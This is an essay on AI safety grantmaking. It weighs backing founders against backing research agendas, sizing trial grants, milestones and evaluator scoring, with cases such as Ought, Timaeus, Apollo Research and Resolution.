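Plans in AI safety go out of date quickly. A group funded to build a difficult test for AI models may find that new models can pass it before the group has finished hiring. Founders also learn a lot in their first six months that neither they nor the funder could have known at the start. If the agenda is likely to change, the funder is mostly choosing the person who will write the next one.

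In 2026, Coefficient Giving's global health staff put out a call for work on preparing for advanced AI, particularly in poorer countries. Mousa, a program officer there, explains that nobody knows how AI will develop, so the team cares more about getting people to work on the main parts of the problem than about funding projects it specified in advance.

Reviewers can also be wrong about which plan is good. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi applied in 1980 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, for money for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money and put nearly all his effort into the third project. Four years later the reviewers wrote that they were glad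 he had ignored them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. People rarely tell stories about scientists who ignored their reviewers and failed, so this is weak evidence that reviewers are usually wrong. But if the NIH had held Capecchi to the approved plan, it would have missed the most valuable result of its grant.

A bad plan is also easier to fix than a bad choice of founder, because a donor who loses confidence in the head of a nonprofit usually can't replace them and can only stop funding the organization.

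Some funders give money mainly because of the founder. Manifund gives people called regrantors a budget to grant at their own discretion. One of them, Joel Becker, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and his published reasons begin with the founder's competence. Becker added that colleagues had heavily influenced his view, so the grant also relied on their judgement of the founder.

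Backing the person means judging more than talent. Warren Weaver ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences program for over 20 years. In notes for new staff, quoted by the science blog Nintil, he described a man who was almost surely the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, but who swore so violently and washed so little that most people refused to work with him. The man had no students and no job. Weaver also advised staff to fund only candidates of unquestioned excellence and to treat any hesitation as a no. Few untested founders would meet that standard, because something about them is nearly always still unknown.

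### The case for backing the agenda

A capable founder with a poor plan can waste more talent than a mediocre one, because good people will agree to work for them. If four strong researchers spend two years on a question that doesn't matter, the field loses eight years of work that other groups would have wanted, a loss that goes beyond the salaries in the budget. Ability can also increase the harm a bad plan does, since a gifted advocate may get a misguided law passed where a clumsy one might be ignored.

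A large funder can often see what the field lacks better than any one founder can, because it reads hundreds of proposals and hears about plans that nobody has announced. A founder who has spent five years inside one research group may propose something excellent without knowing that two other teams are already doing it.

Outsiders can check an agenda more easily than a judgement of character. A grantmaker can send a plan to three experts without the founder's name on it and publish the reasons for liking it. Funders judge people from private calls, short meetings and interviews that predict performance only modestly, and they tend to favor candidates their friends know.

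The argument for backing the person also depends on able people changing course when they should. But by the time a plan starts to fail, the founder has hired specialists to carry it out and told donors that it will work, and an able founder may just be better at defending the plan.

Some funders mostly evaluate the project. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, asks whether a project could be among the most important in its field, whether similar work would soon happen anyway, whether the project might have harmful consequences, and whether its cost is reasonable. It considers the team's ability as part of feasibility. This suits research grants, where the applicant usually has a defined question and an employer, but a new organization will probably face several decisions in its first year that its proposal didn't mention.

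The value of a founder's flexibility depends on whether they can try a second plan. Suppose a gifted founder has a plan with a 10 percent chance of working. If it fails, there is a 60 percent chance that they notice in time to try another, which would have a 50 percent chance of working. An ordinary founder has a better first plan, with a 30 percent chance of working, but only a 10 percent chance of noticing a failure in time, and their second plan would have a 30 percent chance of working. The gifted founder succeeds 37 percent of the time and the ordinary one 32 percent. But if the money runs out with the first plan, or the funder insists on that plan, their chances are 10 and 30 percent, and the ordinary founder is the better choice.

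### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument for risky grants in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy. He argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good philanthropy does, as they do for most of the profits in venture capital. His examples included the research behind the contraceptive pill, which one wealthy donor largely paid for. He argued that a funder that wants such successes should be willing to support work that is more than 90 percent likely to fail, if success would do enough good, and to act without strong evidence or expert agreement.

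Karnofsky's argument for hits-based giving partly supports both backing the person and backing the agenda. He favored finding strong leaders and giving them money with few conditions, which is a bet on the person. He also wanted funders to choose causes that are important, neglected and tractable, and to consider the best case for each grant. By that standard, even a brilliant founder is a poor candidate if their agenda would achieve little in the best case.

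EA Funds gives the same reasoning for its new AI fund. The argument is persuasive for founding grants, because a funder that required proof of management ability would never fund anyone's first organization. But it has two weaknesses.

Nobody can estimate small chances well. A $500,000 grant with a 5 percent chance of producing something worth $20 million is worth $1 million on average, twice its cost. If the chance is really 1 percent, the grant is worth $200,000 and the funder should say no. A funder can't soon learn from its own grants which estimate is right, because 20 such grants would produce no successes 36 percent of the time if the chance were 5 percent, and 82 percent of the time if it were 1 percent. Almost any weak proposal can therefore pass as a possible hit. A grantmaker can guard against this by writing down what the hit would be, who would have to do what for it to happen,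 and why this founder could bring it about.

The loss from a failed project may also exceed the grant, since some AI safety projects do damage. A failed company eventually runs out of customers and closes, but a disappointing nonprofit can last for years if its funders keep renewing its grants out of loyalty. The loss then includes every renewal and the work its staff could have done elsewhere.

### Calls that ask for both

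Most funders consider both the person and the agenda. Coefficient Giving's call for Project Tailwind opens with a claim about agendas, that there are basic problems nobody owns, and a claim about people, that talent is the bottleneck. The call also accepts ideas outside its list of initiatives, because Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to have strong opinions about how to reduce AI risk.

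The smallest Tailwind grants usually pay for research or planning, so that founders can develop an idea, build a team and find out whether the approach works. A team that tests several ideas and makes progress on one can then apply for more. The person therefore matters most at the beginning, and the agenda has to justify larger grants. Applicants who want to replace a listed initiative should explain why the listed version would fail, since one of the funder's grantmakers has already endorsed it.

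A published list also affects what people propose. Nintil points out that researchers design projects around what they expect funders to support, so a funder that chooses only among proposals may never hear its applicants' best ideas. A grantmaker can ask every finalist what they would do if the list didn't exist.

Astralis Foundation judges applicants and applications under separate headings in its 2026 funding call on middle powers. It describes five categories of work it wants, from helping governments see what is at stake to helping the United States and China coordinate, and lists what it won't fund. Applicants have some freedom within those limits. For example, Astralis names countries it has in mind but will consider others. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Its estimate that a first application takes under an hour assumes the applicant already has a project in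 mind, so the call suits people with an idea better than able people still looking for one.

Any funder benefits from scoring the founder and the plan separately. A grantmaker who gives the founder an 8 and the plan a 4 can see that the plan needs more scrutiny, which a single 6 for the whole proposal would not show. Separate scores also make a grantmaker who is charmed by the founder less likely to overrate the plan.

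Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* has two tracks, one for projects, programs, new teams and new organizations, and the other for career funding. Separate tracks let an able person without a good plan apply as an individual instead of inventing an organization to qualify. The ARM Fund has no such division. It prefers a clear theory of change, but will fund work with a vaguer one if it believes the project is good enough.

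### Evidence from scientific research

Nobody seems to have compared AI safety grants awarded for the founder with those awarded for the agenda. The nearest evidence comes from medical research, where the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, funds scientists for several years at a time and says it selects "people, not projects". Its scientists can drop an approach that isn't working, whereas the standard NIH grant pays for a specific project with defined results.

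Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and depended mostly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect of people taking more risks. The two groups' results began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments.

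These estimates are probably too high. According to Nintil, the HHMI scientists already had more than twice as many papers in the top 1 percent before their appointment, and HHMI's judges may have noticed promise that publication records don't capture. A simpler method based on the change in each scientist's output gives an increase of about 44 percent in top papers, less than half the preferred figure. HHMI scientists also didn't publish more papers per dollar.

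A more important limit for this question is that the prize juries had also chosen scientists for their promise, not for a project. The difference between the two groups was how funders treated them afterwards. HHMI gave its scientists long support, detailed feedback and freedom to change direction, while the prize winners had to keep winning project grants. The study is therefore decent evidence for giving founders latitude once they are chosen, but very little evidence that funders should choose them by their record instead of their plan.

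The NIH's five-year Director's Pioneer Award resembles HHMI's program. Of 21 winners who gave interviews, seven had changed what they set out to study and six thought their project had failed. Two thirds of those interviewed therefore stuck to roughly what they had proposed, although the NIH had chosen them to explore freely. This is a reason for funders to read the plan even when they are backing the person.

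The winners' best papers did very well, but the same money would have paid for about twice as many papers if spent on ordinary NIH grants. About 80 percent of the applicants who didn't get the award still pursued their idea at least partly, with other grants or no funding. Established scientists can do this because a university pays their salary. Untested founders often can't continue after a rejection, so the field may lose more when a funder turns one down than when it turns down a professor.

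### Evidence from start-ups

*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. About 95 percent named the management team as an important factor in choosing investments, and 47 percent called it the most important. More than half thought the team was the main reason their past investments had succeeded or failed.

Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, ran an experiment on AngelList, a website where start-ups look for money. They sent nearly 17,000 emails about 21 start-ups to about 4,500 investors, and randomly varied whether each email included facts about the founders, the company's progress, or its existing investors. Investors were about 13 percent more likely to click through when they saw a strong founding team. The other two kinds of information made no clear difference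 on average, though the least experienced investors responded to all three.

Investors who knew the industry responded to the team as strongly as other investors did, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This is evidence against the explanation that investors use the team as a clue to the quality of an idea they can't judge. Bernstein's explanation is that even experts need somebody else to carry out the idea.

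The survey records what investors believe, and people often attribute results to whoever was in charge. The experiment is much stronger evidence about what catches an investor's attention, but it measured clicks rather than investments or the success of companies. Bernstein and colleagues do present evidence that relying on the team is a rational strategy, but their information about teams was the kind that fits in an email, such as where founders had studied or worked. AI safety funders who respond to the same information will favor people from famous laboratories.

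*Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) instead tracks 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan, through their initial public offering, to a few years afterwards. Almost none changed its main line of business, but the managers changed much more. About 72 percent of the chief executives in the early plans still had the job when the company went public, and only 44 percent did at the end. The paper concludes that investors should give somewhat more weight to the business than they do. Steven Kaplan also worked on the survey in which investors said the opposite.

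All 50 companies did well enough to go public, so the study can't show whether failed companies had worse ideas or worse managers. Good founders may also have chosen the businesses that lasted. Still, the study is the only one of the three that followed companies over many years, and its findings are a reason not to assume that successful organizations constantly reinvent themselves.

The person matters more in a founding grant to a nonprofit than in a start-up investment, for two reasons. Venture investors often sit on the board and can replace a founder who is no longer up to the job, but Coefficient Giving discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards. Kaplan and colleagues also found more management turnover in companies that had built up assets such as patents, which stay behind when people leave. A new research group owns little besides computers and might not survive its founder's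 departure.

A research nonprofit has no customers whose reactions would reveal a bad plan, so a funder can't count on an able founder to discover the mistake. This is a good reason to examine the agenda closely before making the first grant. A funder also shouldn't expect the full benefit of a founder's freedom to appear early, since established scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute took at least four years to pull ahead of their peers.

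### Ought

The researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller founded the nonprofit Ought to study factored cognition, which means solving hard problems by splitting them into many small tasks that people can each do without knowing the whole problem. If this works, people might supervise a very capable AI system by checking small pieces of its reasoning, even when nobody can check its final answer.

LTFF gave Ought $10,000 in 2018 and $50,000 in 2019. It thought the approach was worth trying and the team was strong. The first grant was small because Ought had more trouble finding staff than money, and LTFF made it partly to show what kind of organization it would support. With the second grant, LTFF also wanted to make Ought less dependent on the two sources that supplied nearly all its money.

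Open Philanthropy gave a larger grant of $525,000 in 2018, backing both the agenda and the founder's willingness to change it. It relied on its advisor Paul Christiano, who was excited about the plan, and on its impression that Stuhlmüller would notice problems and adjust.

Ought's agenda did change. Its early experiments used human participants because language models weren't good enough for the work. As the models improved, the team began building Elicit, a research assistant that finds papers and summarizes what they report. In 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and raised $9 million from investors. It raised another $22 million in 2025.

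Whether the grants to Ought succeeded depends on what the funders were backing. If they were backing factored cognition, success would have been a convincing demonstration that splitting up problems works, or a method that AI developers adopted to supervise their models. Ought published useful experiments and helped popularize checking how a system reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. But its experiments didn't settle whether splitting up problems works, so by this standard the grants succeeded only in part.

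Ought looks much better as a bet on people. The founders noticed that technology had overtaken their first method, moved to a better one, and built something that many researchers chose to use. Funders who back the person expect good founders to do this, and few untested founders do as well.

A safety funder, however, was paying to reduce risk from AI, not to build a successful software company. The team had argued that tools like Elicit would help people reason about difficult questions and show that AI can do useful work in steps people can inspect. This theory of change is reasonable, but a tool that helps every researcher also helps those who make AI more powerful, and investors have reasons to favor whatever customers will buy. Elicit has probably reduced risk modestly, though nobody can measure the effect well.

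A grantmaker who bets on a person should write down the purpose that must stay the same if the plan changes, because otherwise almost anything a talented founder does later can count as success. For Ought, that purpose might have been "help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do". The founder could then have switched from human participants to language models without asking anyone, but the move to a general research tool would have prompted a conversation with the grantmaker.

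### When to favor each

The person should count for more when the problem is changing quickly, experts disagree about how to approach it, and a wrong turn would waste only time and money. A founder who wants to study how AI agents behave in large groups may be asking different questions in a year, and a team of two can change direction in a week. It helps a great deal if the founder has abandoned a cherished project before and can explain why. The grant also has to last long enough for the founder to try a second plan.

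The agenda should count for more when the work has a fixed purpose or deadline, when mistakes could hurt people outside the organization, or when redirecting the work would be expensive. If a new law will require outside audits of AI companies in 18 months, a brilliant founder who loses interest in auditing is a poor choice. If a project handles dangerous biological information, the agenda should count for more however good the founder's references are. A careful agenda also matters more when several competent people could carry it out, because the funder can keep looking for a founder without losing the project.

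There is, by definition, little evidence about an untested founder, so the grantmaker should give more weight to the agenda unless someone trustworthy has seen the candidate change course under pressure. If the candidate is exceptional but the plan is poor, paying them for a few months to work out a better one risks less money than funding an organization with four employees.

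## Choosing the size and terms of the first grant

A trial grant is a small, time-limited first grant whose results help a funder decide whether to commit much more. Many founding grants work this way, whether or not the funder calls them trials. One form is a few months' pay for an exceptional person with a weak plan. Interviews and references leave a grantmaker unsure how an untested founder will run a team, and nine months of running one will resolve much of that uncertainty. If the founder does badly, the funder has lost a few hundred thousand dollars instead of several million. The founder loses less too, because someone who finds out that they hate managing people can go back to research without first dismissing ten employees.

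A trial is informative only if a weak founder would probably fail it. Someone who has written ten good papers will probably write another, so paying them to work alone for a year mostly confirms what the funder already knew. If the funder doubts the founder's ability to manage people, the grant should pay for at least one or two employees. The funder can then look at whom the founder hired, how long it took, and what the founder did when somebody's work fell behind.

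If a funder doubts the research agenda, the trial should test the agenda's weakest assumption. Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, started in 2023 as a planned six-month project. Its approach would be useful if many important structures appear in sudden shifts called phase transitions. At launch, Timaeus acknowledged that nobody knew how common these shifts were and made finding out a top priority. After its first four months, it considered the basic premises of its approach validated. Founders have an interest in reaching that conclusion, so a funder should agree with them at the start on what result would count as validation and who will judge it.

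### How large first grants are

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers three sizes of grant, and several other funders offer much smaller ones.

| Source of money | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000–$2M | 9–18 months, usually for research or planning |
| Tailwind, seed | $2M–$20M | 18–36 months, to launch and grow an organization |
| Tailwind, scale | $20M–$200M or more | For a world-class founding team or an organization with a strong track record |
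| BlueDot Impact, after its Incubator Week | Up to $200,000 | Available within two weeks |
| LTFF, closed August 2026 | Mostly $5,000–$200,000 | For individuals and new projects |
| Manifund regrantors | $2,500–$335,000 among the grants it calls its top hits | One regrantor can decide alone |
| Grantmaking.ai | $5,000–$50,000 | Fast grants from a $1M round |

Tailwind's smallest grant size covers very different situations. A grant of $200,000 over nine months comes to about $22,000 a month, enough for one or two people and little else. A grant of $2 million over 18 months comes to about $111,000 a month, which could pay for eight or nine people if each costs $144,000 a year, including taxes and benefits. The smaller grant can test an idea, but a funder would need the larger one to learn much about whether the founder can manage a team.

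Founders can apply for their next grant before the current one ends. Coefficient Giving wants a team whose idea is going well after three months to apply for seed funding then. It will give pre-seed money to people without a legal entity, but a team seeking seed funding must have one or be ready to set one up quickly. Being able to apply early removes much of the harm a small first grant could do to a founder who turns out to be excellent. But the application may be rejected, so the founder still can't assure a new employee that the organization will exist in a year.

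Small funders compete mainly on speed and on being willing to fund a project before others do. In *April 2023*, Bergal (2023) reported that LTFF's median response time was 29 days, when monthly applications had risen from about 35 in late 2021 to about 90. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes that project's $1 million round as a way to test a public database of people and projects seeking AI safety money.

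Very small grants can work as trials if they pay for a few weeks of work at the right time. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), the regrantor Joel Becker gave Rob Long $7,200 in 2023 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. Long would otherwise have spent those weeks applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and tested one of Anthropic's models for signs relevant to its welfare. The founder of ChinaTalk, a publication about technology in China, used a $38,000 grant to cut back on paid consulting. ChinaTalk was then a part-time operation with a $35,000 annual budget, and it now has five full-time staff.

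Manifund chose these cases to raise money for its program, so they are evidence that a small grant can matter, but not of how often it does. Manifund also plans to treat its regrantors much like trial grantees. Under its more ambitious plan for 2026, 20 less proven regrantors would start with $50,000 each, and 15 proven ones would start with $200,000 each.

### Four grant histories

The table lists public grants to four AI safety research groups, Apollo Research, METR, FAR.AI and Timaeus. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behavior. METR measures what models can do on their own and how risky that is. FAR.AI, which the former LTFF manager Adam Gleave co-founded, runs research projects and events for the field.

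| Organization | First grants | Later grants |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 2023: $1.54M (Open Philanthropy), $643,000 (SFF), $335,000 (Manifund) | 2024: $2.18M (Open Philanthropy), $251,000 (SFF). 2026: $315,000 (SFF) |
| METR | 2023: $3.25M (SFF) | 2024: $204,000. 2025: $548,000. 2026: $2.2M (all SFF) |
| FAR.AI | 2022: $524,000 (SFF), $625,000 (Open Philanthropy) | 2023: $3.56M (SFF), $460,000 (Open Philanthropy). 2024: $4.56M (Open Philanthropy), $383,000 (SFF). 2025: $919,000 (SFF). 2026: $875,000 (SFF) |
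| Timaeus | 2023: $143,000 (Manifund), $455,000 (SFF) | 2024: $343,000 (SFF). 2025: $3.5M (Coefficient Giving), $276,000 (SFF). 2026: $829,000 (SFF) |

The SFF figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list. For 2025 and 2026, each figure is the total of the separate amounts listed for that group. The table leaves out private donors, other foundations and at least one Open Philanthropy grant to FAR.AI.

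Apollo's first grant was large because the organization launched with eight people. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. The second grant, listed in Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support*, came 11 months later and was about 40 percent larger. Apollo now has around 40 people.

METR's first grant was larger still because METR wasn't really new. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that already paid its staff, so SFF could see the team at work before funding it separately. When a founder starts inside an existing organization, funders can evaluate them without making a trial grant.

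FAR.AI's funding grew in stages. It started with the SFF money and Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*. In the first half of 2023, SFF gave it about six times as much as in the previous round, and Good Ventures lists another $460,000 that year. In 2024 it got its first general grant meant to last three years, for $2.16 million, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*. In January 2026 it announced over $30 million in new commitments from several funders, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

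One funder's grants are a poor measure of how a group is doing. SFF's support for METR fell by 94 percent between 2023 and 2024 and then rose more than tenfold by 2026, while METR's reputation grew throughout. All four groups survived, so a useful comparison would also need groups that got a first grant in 2022 or 2023 and then closed. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of them.

Timaeus started smallest and grew the most. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20 percent of that grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the original $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's regrantors had ever received to give away.

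This calculation measures how much later funders paid, not how much good Timaeus did. The 20 percent is a guess, and a group can attract a large grant and achieve little with it. Timaeus would probably have found other money without Manifund, as Manifund concedes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. The more convincing claim there is Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland's recollection that the first grant let the group start months earlier. Hoogland also thinks that because Manifund publishes its grants, SFF and others could see who had backed Timaeus and why, which helped it get money from them.

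### What a trial is worth

Suppose a founder has a 20 percent chance of building an organization worth $30 million to the funder, and otherwise builds nothing of value. The organization costs $6 million. If the funder commits all of it at once, it breaks even on average, because 20 percent of $30 million is $6 million.

Now suppose the funder spends $0.5 million on a trial and pays the other $5.5 million only if the founder passes. Good founders pass 80 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent. Out of 100 such founders, 16 good ones and 16 weak ones pass. The funder spends $50 million on the trials and $176 million on the 32 who pass, and gets 16 organizations worth $480 million in total. The net gain is $254 million, or about $2.5 million per founder tested.

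The trial's gain comes from the 68 founders who fail it, since the funder saves $5.5 million on each. Four of them were good, so rejecting them loses $120 million in value. Half of those who pass are weak, so the second grant is risky even after a fairly accurate trial.

| Version of the example | Average result per founder |
|---|---|
| $6M at once | $0 |
| Trial that 80% of good and 20% of weak founders pass | Gain of $2.5M |
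| Less accurate trial, which 60% of good and 40% of weak founders pass | Gain of $0.7M |
| Accurate trial, but half the good founders refuse a short grant | Gain of $0.6M |
| Accurate trial, but the delay destroys 53% of the value | About $0 |
| Trial that reveals nothing, because half of each group passes | Loss of $0.25M |

The fourth row matters most for someone designing a grant. If half the good founders turn down the short grant and take a job elsewhere, about three quarters of the gain disappears, even though the trial is just as accurate. If the delay also destroys a quarter of the value, almost none of the gain remains.

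The best choice also depends on how promising the founder looked at the start. With the same costs and an accurate trial, a founder with less than about an 8 percent chance of success isn't worth funding even for a trial. One with more than about a 47 percent chance should get all the money at once, because a trial would lose more by turning away good founders than it would save. If the delay from a trial destroys a tenth of the value, this threshold falls to about 38 percent. Few people who have never led an organization would look that promising, so a trial makes sense for most untested founders.

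The 80 and 20 percent figures are only illustrations, because no AI safety funder seems to have published how well trial results predicted later success. Trials also take up grantmakers' time, which the example leaves out. A hundred trials require a hundred decisions about whom to fund and a hundred more about who passed, so a funder with plenty of money but few staff may reasonably prefer fewer, larger grants.

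### What venture capitalists learned about stages

Start-up investors almost always pay in stages. In 1995, Paul Gompers studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors reviewed a company and decided on further funding more often in industries with few physical assets and high research spending. Outsiders find it especially hard to tell whether such companies are doing well, and there is little to sell if they fail. An AI safety research group fits this description closely, which is an argument for funding it in short stages.

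Xuan Tian found in 2011 that investors based far from a company split their money into more and smaller rounds. Companies funded in stages were more likely to go public and to survive afterwards, but only when the investor was far away. A plausible reason is that stages substitute for monitoring the company closely. According to 80,000 Hours, some grantmakers talk to a grantee every other week and others once a year. A grantmaker who expects to talk every other week can probably make a longer first grant, because they will hear about problems anyway.

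Staged funding is riskier for a grantee than for a growing company, which can usually find another investor if the first one drops out. An AI safety group that loses its main funder may have to close. An investor's small first payment also buys a stake in the company. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, for example, gives safety start-ups $100,000 for a right to future shares at a price that values the company at no more than $10 million. That comes to about 1 percent of the company, and the stake becomes more valuable if later investors pay more. Manifund would like later donors to repay early ones, which SFF's speculation grants already do in a limited way.

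### The costs of a short first grant

Short grants make it hard to hire. In early 2024 Timaeus had money only until October and was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety. Its team accepted this because they believed in the work, but expected to lose excellent researchers in the long run. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, also described recruiting as partly limited by fundraising, especially given what AI companies now pay (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). A researcher with a permanent job has good reason to decline an offer from a group that may close within months, and the people who accept may have fewer alternatives. The funder may then be judging the founder with a weaker team than a longer grant would have allowed.

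A fast decision helps founders who have other offers, and so does a longer commitment. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that its seed grant to two lab researchers with other offers probably wouldn't have happened if the funder had moved more slowly. One cheap way to make a longer commitment is to guarantee the founder's own salary for longer than the organization's budget. Nine extra months at $150,000 a year would cost about $135,000 with taxes and benefits. In the worked example, persuading an extra tenth of the good founders to accept a trial is worth about $380,000 per founder approached, so the guarantee pays for itself if it persuades about one good founder in 28.

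Fundraising also takes up part of the trial period. If a founder has a nine-month grant and the funder takes three months to decide on the next one, the founder has to apply by the end of month six. If the first employee starts in month four, the application can cover at most three months of managing anyone, and the founder will have spent part of that time writing it. With an 18-month grant, it could cover a year. A funder that decides within six weeks would get another six weeks of evidence in either case, so quick decisions make short trials more informative.

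Applicants who ask for a long runway may get only part of it. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked on Manifund's website for $670,000 to extend its runway from six months to about a year and pay for four projects. It received $80,680, or 12 percent. According to the group's own account in Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), Timaeus didn't try to complete all four projects, partly because of the funding shortfall and partly because its priorities changed, and grants from elsewhere kept it going. A funder that can pay only a small part of a request should ask which part the founder would drop, because otherwise neither of them will know what the trial was testing.

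### Conditions and milestones

A grantmaker also has to decide what terms to attach. 80,000 Hours lists several possibilities, including an unrestricted grant and a guarantee of more money if the grantee reaches certain milestones. Such a guarantee solves much of the hiring problem, because a founder with $500,000 and a written promise of $5.5 million more for reaching the milestones can tell candidates exactly what has to happen for the job to last. The funder must keep the money available and accept that it may have to pay a founder it has started to doubt.

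Venture capitalists use similar terms. In a 2003 paper, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 investments and found that the contracts often tied investors' rights to financial and non-financial measures that both sides could observe. If the company did badly, the investors generally gained full control. A grantmaker can usually only stop paying, so a condition adds only paperwork unless the funder would stop paying when it isn't met.

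Founders will work towards whatever the milestone measures. If the condition is four hires by June, a founder who has found three good people has a strong reason to take a mediocre fourth. If it is two papers, the founder may split one good result in half. A milestone is harder to game if it depends on a decision by someone outside the organization. For a group that plans to test AI models for dangerous abilities, the milestone could be that a company gives it access to an unreleased model and then changes something because of its findings. But outsiders can be slow or unfair, so a founder shouldn't lose all further funding because a company's lawyers took five months to sign an agreement.

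Able founders often change their plans, so the milestones need to be adjustable. The grantmaker and founder could agree that either can propose a replacement milestone at any check-in and that the grantmaker will answer within two weeks. The grantmaker should also say in advance what would make it refuse, such as the founder hiring nobody or hiding a serious problem.

Many founding grants have few formal restrictions of this kind. SFF describes nearly all its grants as general support, including first ones. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo money for startup costs first and general support later, but its earliest listed grant to FAR.AI was already general support. Leaving a $200,000 grant unrestricted is probably sensible, because the funder can learn most of what it needs from how the founder chooses to spend the money.

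### Resolution

Coefficient Giving sometimes makes a large first grant. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, until then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving calls this its largest AI safety grant to date and an example of its wish to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and Coefficient Giving will be Resolution's only funder at the start.

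Resolution, originally called Sequent, wants to find reasons to trust that an AI system that behaves well in testing will also behave well in conditions that are hard to control. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to have AI systems do much of the work. At launch, it aimed to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have 40–80 full-time staff within two years.

Its founders gave three main reasons for starting large. Ideas from separate areas could fill each other's gaps if the researchers worked together daily, whereas groups that exchange ideas every six months would get few chances to do this before very powerful AI arrives. AI companies may give their best models only to outside groups with strong security, which is expensive for a small organization. Research that relies heavily on AI also needs a lot of computing. The first reason is the most interesting for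 a funder, because a trial with six people couldn't have shown whether 60 people from different fields would help each other.

Even so, only $108 million of the $160 million grant is a base. The other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. These conditions match the main uncertainties, since Resolution can't spend money well on researchers it fails to recruit. The public announcement gives no thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how hard the conditions are to meet.

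Much of the testing had also happened before the grant. Irving had led research teams at DeepMind and helped develop the method most companies now use to train models on human preferences. The institute's alignment team, part of which joined Resolution, had run a £30 million research funding program, and the founders of Timaeus had kept a small organization going for three years. The two groups had worked together. In the worked example above, it would be right to skip the trial if the funder thought they had a better than even chance of success.

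A grant this large still carries risks that no track record removes. Nobody on the founding team had run an independent nonprofit of 80 people, although Resolution plans to leave hiring and research direction largely to a handful of research directors under Irving. Its founders say all their research bets could fail. They also acknowledge that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is holding back AI safety funding, and that their own recruiting may worsen it. A grant condition that rewards hiring could make the shortage worse. One drawback of a very large first grant is therefore that it draws in people who would otherwise have joined or started smaller organizations.

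An untested founder can't expect terms like these, but can copy the way Resolution tied its next request to results. Even $160 million is a first stage in its plan. If it can show that many lines of research are succeeding in parallel, it plans to ask for at least ten times its first target, which would mean $1 billion or more.

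## Combining evaluators' views into a decision

Evaluators have so little evidence about an untested founder that they can easily reach different conclusions. One may have watched the founder run an excellent course, another may think the agenda is pointless, and the rest may never have heard of the founder. Funders combine these views into a decision in different ways, so a founder who would get a grant under one procedure can be turned down under another.

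### One investigator with senior approval

At Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker investigates a proposal and recommends a grant, which more senior staff approve or reject. The funder doesn't seem to have published how often senior staff reject a recommendation or how many hours an investigation takes.

Under this procedure, one investigator studies a founder's proposal closely. An investigator who likes the founder can spend weeks improving the plan, and can then explain to the approvers why a thin CV shouldn't worry them. But if the investigator isn't interested, probably nobody else will look closely. Approvers are better at catching weak arguments than missing facts, because most of what they know about the founder comes from the investigator. They also can't help a founder whose proposal never reaches them.

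### Scores and votes

In 2023, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) assessed each application and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 in August 2023, so the fund would have approved an application averaging 2.7 in June 2023 but rejected it in August. The ARM Fund uses the same scale and expected to set its threshold between 2.5 and 3.

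A score of zero meant the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm. Managers didn't all use the scale this way. One gave a low positive score to applications that looked slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote that manager. Another gave such applications a negative score and offered to withdraw it if others felt strongly. Managers scored carefully only near the threshold, since a clear yes or no didn't need precision. The average score is therefore a rough guide to how good an application was.

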